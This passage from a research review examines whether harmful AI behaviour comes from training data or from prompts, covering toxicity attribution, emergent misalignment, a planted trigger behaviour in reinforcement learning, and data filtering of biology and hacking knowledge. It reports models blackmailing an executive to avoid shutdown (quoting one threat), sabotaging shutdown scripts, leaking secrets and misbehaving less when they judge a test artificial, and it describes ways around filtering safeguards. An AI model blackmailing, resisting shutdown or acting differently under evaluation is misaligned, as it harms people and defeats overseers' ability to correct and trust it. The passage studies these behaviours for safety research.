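| Remove documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Preference tuning after training | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Steer each word with a reward model | 13.8% | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 |

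IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most, but it penalises text, whereas the filters only remove it. Its larger reduction may therefore come from the penalty, and doesn't show that influence scores found more of the causes of toxicity than the classifier did. A penalty teaches the model to avoid toxic words, so the fall from 59.1% to 6.5% isn't an estimate of how much toxicity the model inherited.

The classifier row is closer to such an estimate, since it compares models trained with and without the flagged documents on the same prompts. On non-toxic prompts, removing those documents lowered the toxicity rate from 33.5% to 20.1%. At least part of that 13-point difference meets the definition of inherited harm, though the non-toxic prompts in this collection aren't fully neutral. The classifier had an advantage because it also scored the output. Even so, removing documents that contain toxic text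 worked better than removing those with high standard influence scores. On the 160-million-parameter model, filtering with the classifier cut the toxicity rate by 46%, compared with 33% for discarding the most influential half of the corpus.

### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

Classifiers are less helpful when every training example is harmful. This is the case in many experiments on emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned from narrow training spreads to unrelated subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some bad examples matter more than others.

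They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. On 44 questions about other matters, from burning oil to what it would do as ruler of the world, about 45% of the model's answers were then misaligned. They used the model's own answers to these questions as the query. Worse-than-average answers to a question counted in one direction and better-than-average ones in the other, which again cancels what all the answers share. They then removed different fifths of the training data and retrained, repeating each condition with 12 random seeds:

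| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores predicted actual differences in misalignment throughout the ranking. Compared with training on a random tenth of the examples, training only on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training only on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points.

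Removing the top fifth still had an effect of only 5 points. The toy case helps explain this, because the bad advice was highly redundant. A random 5% of it, roughly 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. When so few examples can teach a behaviour, deleting the most influential ones leaves enough others to teach it. To prevent the behaviour, a developer would have to remove nearly all of the examples.

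Influence also differed from harmfulness. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. EK-FAC scored 0.917, yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but neither trait predicted influence well, and Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

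When the query is a single harmful answer, influence scores can favour documents that merely share its vocabulary or format. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used a more general query, a direction in the model's internal activations that had been linked to a trait such as "evil". The query gradient then gives the parameter changes that would strengthen that direction, rather than those that would make one particular answer more likely.

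They tested this on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned, by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. On Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence changed the "evil" score more than standard influence functions did on all four datasets. A much simpler method, which uses no gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, was competitive in many of the tests. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of about 1,160 seconds. The approach depends on having a direction that represents the harm, and finding one for "evil" may be easier than finding one for false urgency in a shop page.

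The calculation needs both the parameters and the training documents, which makes it harder for anyone outside the company that made the model. They can instead compute scores on an open model and assume that the scores transfer. This worked well for Coalson and colleagues, who found that a model with 160 million parameters was nearly as useful for choosing toxic tokens as the larger models themselves. It worked less well for Paulo and colleagues. For automotive advice, the correlations between scores from different models were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for repeated training of the same model. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Perhaps scores transfer well enough to separate toxic from ordinary text, but not to identify which of several thousand bad answers matters most.

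### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts rather than on a fixed dataset, as in fine-tuning. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether attribution can identify the attempts from which a model learned a new behaviour, using a planted behaviour with a known cause.

The behaviour was to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A few supervised examples introduced this response to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Early in reinforcement learning, some attempts that contained QZXBT then received a bonus reward. In a similar earlier set-up, retraining without the boosted attempts had lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 points in three runs, while removing the same number of random attempts had no effect. The boosted attempts were therefore a real cause of the behaviour and could be used to test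 attribution.

The standard attribution methods identified the training steps containing boosted attempts about as well as a control that ranked steps only by the size of their gradients, with no reference to frobnitz or QZXBT. The standard methods had a precision of about 0.4, when chance was about 0.09. The control's precision was 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and it matched or beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs.

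The training method explains this result because it compares several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts receive the same reward, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Giving some attempts a bonus makes their rewards differ, which produces a gradient. The scores had identified steps in which the model learned something, but not what it learned. Among the early steps that did have gradients, every method performed at chance, partly because the analysis gave all the attempts in a step one shared score.

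Scoring attempts separately produced unstable results. After a correction for how fluent each attempt was, the three runs gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Generating new attempts from the second model changed its result from 0.62 to 0.53, indistinguishable from chance. The gradients of the QZXBT tokens alone pointed towards the behaviour in all three runs, so scoring tokens may be more promising than scoring whole attempts, as it was for toxicity.

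This test used one small model with one artificial behaviour, and a harm spread over a whole response might be harder to trace. The gradient-size control takes little compute and would be useful elsewhere. An audit that attributes a harm to particular training data should show that its scores do better than a ranking that ignores the harm.

### Why a score can't give the prompt's share

All the scores so far are derivatives of $f = \log p(y \mid x)$ with respect to the weight of a training document, with the prompt $x$ held fixed. Suppose the prompt contains a sales goal, and a certain shop page has a high influence on the false countdown in the model's output. That score is compatible with the goal having raised the rate of false countdowns by 50 percentage points or not at all.

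The scores also cannot be added up to give the data's share, with the remainder going to the prompt. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the documents sum to zero, so their influences do too. In the toy case, the 100 documents with the habit have a total influence of $100 \times 0.9 = 90$ and the 900 without it have $900 \times (-0.1) = -90$, so the total for the corpus is zero even though the model learned everything from it.

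Measuring the prompt's effect doesn't require attribution at all, since anyone can run the model with and without the sales goal. Attribution might instead help explain why the goal has the effect it does. Take one generated page $y$ with a false countdown, and compute each document's influence on it twice, once under the neutral prompt $x_0$ and once under the sales prompt $x_1$. Because influence is linear in $f$, the difference is itself an influence score:

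$$I_1(m) - I_0(m) = \text{influence of } m \text{ on } \log\frac{p(y \mid x_1)}{p(y \mid x_0)}$$

The fraction is the factor by which the sales goal multiplies the probability of that page. A document with a large positive difference has made the model more responsive to the goal. Some invented scores show how this could separate two kinds of document:

| Training document | Neutral prompt | Sales prompt | Difference |
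|---|---|---|---|
| Shop page with a false countdown | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Guide to raising sales through urgency | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shop page supports the countdown under either prompt, as expected of an inherited habit. The guide matters mainly when the prompt mentions sales, so it contributes to the interaction between corpus and prompt. If real scores looked like this, removing shop pages with false countdowns would do little to reduce the extra harm caused by a sales goal in the prompt.

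None of the studies here made this comparison. The output would have to be identical under both prompts, or the difference would also reflect changes in wording. The scores should be averaged over many pages, because a single page can't show a rate of harm, and preferably after subtracting the scores for matching pages without the countdown. The equation would not hold for methods that scale every gradient to the same length, as TrackStar does, because each prompt's scores would then be on a different scale. Even then, the result would be a prediction about small changes in the weight of single documents. Confirming it would require removing the guides as a group, retraining, and measuring the rate of false countdowns under both prompts.

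## Blackmail in tests of AI agents

The causes of blackmail by AI agents are still in dispute. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails, as well as write text. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that models from several developers would threaten to expose an executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down. Critics answered that the prompt had left the models few other options. A year later, Anthropic attributed the blackmail to text about evil AI in the training data.

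### The test

Anthropic gave each model the role of Alex, an AI that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. The prompt included company emails, which revealed that an executive called Kyle Johnson was about to replace Alex and was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, Claude threatened to tell Johnson's wife and the board about the affair, and wrote: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

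The researchers varied two features of the prompt. To create a goal conflict, they set a goal in the system prompt, such as "Your primary goal is to serve American interests", and added emails that showed the company taking a more global direction. To create a threat, they added emails announcing that a new system would replace Alex that day. When there was a threat but no goal conflict, the new system had the same priorities as Alex and simply performed better. A control version had neither feature. They tested 16 models, with 100 samples for each rate. These are the results for some of them:

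| Model | Goal conflict and threat | Threat alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% | 0% |

The main test of a goal conflict without a threat used a different scenario, in which the model could leak confidential blueprints to a rival company. Every model leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%.

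The blackmail rates leave out some other harmful acts. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that uses a version of the test, instructs its automated judge to count a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies that it will leak the information unless they comply. Under that rule, the judge wouldn't count one of Anthropic's samples, in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system and emailed Kyle's wife about the affair.

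Since no model blackmailed anyone in the control version, there is no harm in default output for the corpus to explain. All 96 points for Claude Opus 4 are therefore instruction-induced. But the corpus could still have made the prompt more effective. Let $x_1$ be the prompt with the threat and the goal conflict, and let $D^-$ be the corpus without the documents that Anthropic blames. The disputed claim is then

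$$h(D^-, T, x_1) < h(D, T, x_1)$$

This claim is about how the training data and the prompt interact, so it can be true even though the harm would not have occurred without the prompt.

### The case against the prompt

Anthropic's researchers revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often. They also wrote the emails to rule out alternatives to blackmail, implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable and that anyone who took over Kyle's job would make the same decision. The 96% rate is therefore the result of a search for a high rate, and is weak evidence of how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case outside tests. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce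 results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers.

The prompt also resembles the start of a thriller. Anthropic acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage should later go off. An affair mentioned shortly before a 5 p.m. deadline looks like a detail that will matter later in the plot, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting what comes next.

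Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticize such tests more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare the tests to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. In the blackmail test, a model receives a role, an objective and an unethical way to achieve it, so a model that resorts to blackmail may only be following instructions. They compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves off stage.

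GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when the prompt no longer set a goal, so instruction-following explains its behavior well. But it is a poor explanation for Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in 86% of samples without a goal. In another condition, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, and it still did so 37% of the time.

The comparison with an actor is compatible with inheritance from training data. An actor can improvise a gangster only because he has seen or read about gangsters, and a model likewise needs some source for the role. Summerfield and colleagues write that training data contain many human schemes to deceive others or gain power, and that models can probably copy and generalise them. They mainly object to treating the role as evidence of what a model would do elsewhere.

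Anthropic also tested whether it matters if the model takes the scenario to be real. The researchers added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and that it should first consider which:

| What the model concluded | Share of 500 samples | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | not reported |

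The model blackmailed Kyle much less often when it concluded that the situation was artificial. We might expect the opposite if it had blackmailed him merely because it was playing a part in a story. But recognising an evaluation is different from recognising a story, because a model that recognises an evaluation may give the answer the evaluator seems to want. Whether the model judged a scenario to be real also wasn't randomly assigned, so whatever led to that judgment might also have led it to blackmail.

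The notice itself, a few neutral sentences about evaluation, seems to have prevented most of the blackmail. Even if every sample with no conclusion had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been only 30%, compared with at least 86% in the versions without the notice.

### Shutdown resistance

A related dispute concerns models that interfere with their own shutdown. In an experiment by Palisade Research, models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some sabotaged the shutdown script to finish the task, which looked to many people like a survival drive.

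Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment in which researchers changed only the instructions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version and counted how often it requested the next problem immediately, thereby accepting the shutdown:

| Instructions about shutdown | Compliance |
|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
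| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The researchers counted any action other than complying as non-compliance, including saving results or trying to submit answers early. The 7% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model resisted shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the 84% version, whenever the model failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In 89% of these cases, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

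When the researchers moved the shutdown request to after the task, so that the two no longer conflicted, Gemini complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, both in this version and when the instructions gave shutdown priority. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

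How much clearer instructions help depends on their wording. The clearest prompt in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's original report, stated that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and Google DeepMind found that its own wording worked better in its own set-up. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt.

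A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that a model can recognise that shutdown would stop it from finishing and still obey a clear order. The model's reasoning about shutdown is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. One of the researchers replied that this reasoning concerned one particular task and was not evidence of a general drive. Under either interpretation, the model need not have read stories about rebellious machines to work out that shutdown would stop it from finishing.

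Ambiguity may also explain some of the remaining blackmail (37%), because Anthropic didn't specify whether its instruction against using personal affairs as leverage took priority over the "primary goal". Researchers could test this by adding a sentence that settles the priority. But ambiguity can't easily explain the blackmail in the version with only a threat, where the model had no assigned goal for the shutdown to interrupt.

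### The case against the corpus

In May 2026, Anthropic posted its own explanation on X. Futurism's *Blame Game* quotes the company as saying it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic added that post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) presents this as a claim about fiction, but "internet text" could also include news reports and research on the dangers of AI.

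*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of the blackmail. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless may have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the behaviour may have spread from other training, such as training for capabilities. The third hypothesis is that safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it may not have taught Claude how to behave as an agent with access to tools. In unfamiliar situations, Claude would then fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it expects from pretraining alone.

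Kutasov and colleagues favour the gap in safety training as the main explanation. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way its training data suggests an AI would act. Their evidence includes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though the rate was still quite high with its own name. This fits the idea that a prompt is evidence about who is speaking, because a different name may weaken the link to the character that safety training shaped. But they did not report this comparison for the blackmail test. The comparison also doesn't establish whether the model draws on fictional AIs or on people when the link weakens.

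Their other experiments changed the training data. They took a base model, trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, and then fine-tuned it on general chats. The stories weren't about blackmail or situations like those in the tests, yet this model misbehaved significantly less than one that wasn't trained on them. A larger collection also included documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. Training on this collection lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

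Models that received this kind of training also kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. All the models improved during that stage, including one trained without the documents. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training had not caused the problem. However, they used only training tasks that target harmlessness, so the result makes it less likely that safety training had rewarded blackmail but doesn't show whether capabilities training had encouraged it.

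The starting model in one of their experiments is better evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause. It had been through only pretraining and fine-tuning on general chats, yet its blackmail rate was already above 60%. Those chats came from an earlier reinforcement learning run, so they might have passed on some of its effects. Still, the result suggests that much of the tendency was present early in training, although it doesn't identify the documents responsible.

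### Whether the remedy reveals the cause

Anthropic added good stories to the training data and never removed the bad ones. With $S$ for the added documents, its experiments show that

$$h(D + S, T, x_1) < h(D, T, x_1)$$

However, the claim about evil AI depends on how a model trained on $D^-$, the corpus without those texts, would behave. Good stories could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from office dramas about people.

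The blog post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes this criticism at length. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. In the comments, the post's author suggests two other explanations for the results. The model might have responded to the story-like cues by drawing on tales of human blackmail, with itself as the disgruntled employee. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power. Either way, a large number of positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency to blackmail. The high rate before reinforcement learning counts against the second explanation but not the first.

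A commenter defended Anthropic's evidence as useful but inconclusive, which seems fair. The experiments show that changing the pretraining prior can affect behaviour even after later training, so the proposed mechanism is at least plausible. The influence scores that Grosse and colleagues computed for an assistant's refusal to shut down are no more conclusive, since the highest-scoring passages were about suffering people as well as a fictional computer.

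A successful fix is weak evidence about what caused a behaviour, as another of Anthropic's remedies shows. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This reduced average misalignment from 22% to about 1% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Both this remedy and the one using stories may strengthen good behaviour, wherever the bad behaviour came from. Inferring the cause from the remedy would give two different explanations for the blackmail: that Claude had been trained on too little ethical advice, or that it had been trained on text about the wrong kind of AI.

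The experiment also can't separate the effect of stories about good AIs from that of stories about good characters in general, because the comparison model wasn't trained on any of the stories. Many stories in a later set showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly and setting healthy boundaries. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. Training another model on similar stories about people would show whether the AI characters matter.

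Later Claude models add little evidence about the cause. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. But the company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and used several other new methods in later models. The data for models pretrained after the test's publication in 2025 could also have included descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on models pretrained before then.

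### Changing what the corpus contains about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed text about AI from the training data of one of the four models they compared. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. For the filtered model, they removed documents that mentioned AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, and replaced them with more samples of the remaining text. The filter flagged about 9% of the data. A second model was trained on an ordinary, unfiltered corpus. The last two were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

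The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, for example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the main set of questions. A second set, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned action:

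| Pretraining data | Main questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows make a comparison missing from Anthropic's research, between $D$ and something close to $D^-$. Removing text about AI lowered misalignment by 14 points on the main questions and 18 on the textbook questions, so that text seems to have made the model choose worse actions. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so stories about evil machines may not explain the whole difference.

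Each question had two answers, and the researchers presented them in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% may therefore reflect only a weak preference on many questions, rather than a strong expectation that AIs behave badly.

Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised misalignment by only 6 points on the main questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some increase in misalignment remained after post-training. More text about evil AI therefore doesn't always produce a worse assistant, contrary to a simple version of Anthropic's explanation.

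The effect of the good examples lasted better. All four models received the same post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning). Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AIs. Post-training narrowed the gap from 36 points to 25, so most of it remained.

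Fiction helped much less than it did in Anthropic's experiments. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues added public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The novels reduced misalignment far less than documents about AIs making high-stakes decisions did. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they portrayed an AI that followed Claude's constitution, but Anthropic also used different models and tests.

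These results are hard to apply to the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues' models were too small to work as agents with long prompts and tools, so the experiment measured which of two actions a model chose, not whether it would find and carry out a blackmail plan. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, because each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They also left out reinforcement learning, and their safety training focused on misuse by users rather than on AIs seeking power. More relevant safety training might have narrowed the gap.

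### How far both explanations can be true

The two explanations are mostly compatible. The prompt supplied the threat, the affair and often the goal, and no model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict. The corpus probably affected how models responded to that prompt. Tice and colleagues' results make this more plausible, though they come from a different test. Anthropic's results show that adding other documents to the training data can greatly reduce blackmail under similar prompts. Post-training also matters. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of careful advice to users nearly eliminated misbehaviour without any change to its pretraining.

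The prompt and stories about evil AI in the training data could both have contributed to the blackmail. The same prompt led Claude Opus 4 to blackmail Kyle in 96% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in none, so it doesn't have this effect on every model that follows instructions. The stories can't explain that difference on their own either, because all 16 models were presumably trained on many of them. The models also differed in post-training and ability, and a less capable one may not have inferred that the affair gave it leverage.

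Anthropic has better evidence that the tendency came from pretraining than that it came from text about evil AI. Researchers could test the narrower claim by giving a base model the same emails, with Alex replaced by a human employee who is about to lose his job to a colleague. If the human character blackmailed Kyle just as often, stories about AI would not be necessary to produce the threat. Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger if only the AI character did so, but confirming it would still require training a capable model without those stories.

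## Choosing between data filtering and post-training

Anthropic concluded that Claude's blackmail came from pretraining, yet it nearly eliminated the behaviour with later training. A remedy therefore doesn't have to act on the stage that caused the harm. However, a model that no longer blackmails anyone in a test may still have the tendency and show it only in situations the test doesn't cover.

### Removal and suppression

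Removal means that a model never learned a behaviour or has lost it, while suppression means that it retains the behaviour but seldom shows it. Suppose one model has never seen a false countdown, while another has seen thousands and then learned in post-training to avoid them. Both would by default write an honest page for the lamp shop, so researchers can only tell them apart by trying to bring the behaviour back.

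One way to test whether post-training removed a behaviour or only suppressed it is to change the context, such as by making the request in another language or giving the model tools. Anthropic's main explanation for the blackmail was that safety training based on ordinary chats had not carried over to agents. If a behaviour returns in an unfamiliar context that doesn't itself supply the behaviour, it was only suppressed. A prompt containing five pages with false countdowns, for example, could teach a model to write a sixth even if the model had never seen a false countdown before.

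Light fine-tuning is another way to test whether a model has retained a harmful behaviour. If a few harmful examples restore the behaviour, the model probably retained it, but it could also have learned it afresh from those examples, so the test needs a comparison model that never had the behaviour. If the suspect model takes 50 training steps to reach some rate of false countdowns and the comparison model takes 2,000, the suspect model must have kept much of what it needed. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, such as an encyclopedia, is a cleaner test because the text doesn't teach the model to fake deadlines. If false countdowns return after this training, the model had retained the behaviour.

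These tests are better at detecting suppression than at confirming removal, because a different prompt or longer training might have restored behaviour that did not return during the test.

### A simple rule and its premises

A simple rule for choosing a remedy is to filter the training data when a harm is inherited, and to use post-training or prompt rules when a prompt induces it. The rule rests on four premises:

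1. A harm comes mainly from the corpus or mainly from the prompt, and tests can show which.
2. The best remedy acts on the source of the harm.
3. Filtering removes what the model would otherwise have learned.
4. Post-training and prompt rules change how a model responds, but leave what it learned from the corpus in place.

Because training data and prompts interact, a harm need not have one main source. In the invented example of two corpora and two prompts, most of the harm was by definition instruction-induced, yet filtering the training data would have prevented nearly all of it because little harm would have remained for the prompt to elicit.

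The best remedy for a harm need not act on its source, because the harm may be easier to stop elsewhere. Lewontin gives the example of metabolic disorders that are entirely genetic but are treated with a diet. Post-training can likewise correct a tendency that a model inherited from its corpus. It made Llama 3.1 8B far less likely to continue non-toxic prompts with toxic text, and Meta didn't have to pretrain the model again. Filtering an existing model's corpus does require pretraining again. Filtering makes more sense if the developer is about to pretrain a new model anyway, since the only extra work is running the filter.

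The last two premises concern what filtering and post-training do to a model, and experiments can test them.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with text on related topics and some without. To measure the result safely, they used questions about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones, such as which viruses can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

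The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, and more than 91% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. A small classifier then selected which flagged documents to drop. This took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The team also tried using the keywords alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage that used more specialised text. When the classifier reviewed the flagged documents from that final stage, it classified nearly half as harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

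Both kinds of filtering worked. Models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Their multiple-choice scores also fell, but these are harder to interpret because models can exploit hints in the options. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

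Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, did about as well as filtering in ordinary tests. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. The Wikipedia text evidently didn't contain the answers, since the filtered models didn't learn them from it. Circuit breaking had therefore suppressed knowledge that filtering had removed.

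The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards did. That much fine-tuning takes only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so a determined group could train the models for longer.

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the facts. The filtered models did well on 1,000 new questions that each came with a scientific abstract giving the answer, because they could still use information they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This matters for agents that can search the web, because they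 can retrieve the information that was filtered out of their training data.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information. They had another model rewrite biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the final stage of pretraining. This was no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models exploit hints in the test. Adding documents has worked elsewhere, as with Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs, but it isn't always more effective than deleting them.

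All of this concerns filtering out facts. A model can't easily infer how a particular virus behaves, so removing the relevant documents keeps that knowledge out of the model, but it can infer how to make a false countdown from an honest timer and some marketing advice. Experiments that filtered for tendencies have had smaller effects. Removing toxic documents reduced toxic output by less than half, and removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by less than half. The premise that filtering removes what a model would have learned therefore holds best for specific knowledge.

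### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A skill can be as hard to filter out as a tendency. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, describes how the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of a model whose weights it planned to publish. The company tested the effect on tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws:

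| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The last two rows compare a large commercial model with and without the material, which is rare. Removing the material lowered the success rate by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57-point rise since the previous model. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved about four in five of these tasks, so it remained very good at hacking.

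*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) helps explain the modest effect. Moonshot had traced the growing skill to security material in the mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, and removed it from both. But it kept general programming tasks and built the new model on Kimi K3, so the new model still had whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as fixing one, so a model that keeps improving at programming will probably keep improving at both.

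The comparison doesn't show whether the 9.5-point loss is permanent. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it on security material, and Maier reports no test of how quickly that would restore the lost skill. O'Brien and colleagues made their models resistant to such fine-tuning by filtering biology text from the start of pretraining, but filtering only the later stages might not have the same effect.

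### What filtering costs

Filters remove useful knowledge along with the harmful kind. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology. But their test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. A vaccine researcher might notice a loss the test wouldn't show.

Filters can also remove the writing of some groups more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the list of banned words used to filter C4, a web corpus, and found that it removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White American English. Some of the banned words are ordinary in one dialect and offensive in another, and others are common in harmless writing about minorities. Filtering this way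 to make a model less offensive may make it serve those groups worse.

A third drawback of filtering is that models may fail to recognise a harm they have seen few examples of. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. The lamp shop's owner might ask the same model to check a finished page for dishonest tricks, and a model trained without false countdowns might not recognise one as dishonest.

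Sorting documents by whether they discuss a harm or engage in it, as Mendu and colleagues did with their "topical" and "toxic" labels, would reduce this last drawback. A developer could remove pages from shops that use false countdowns and keep regulators' warnings about them. This sorting requires a classifier rather than a keyword list.

### Toxic data that made steering easier

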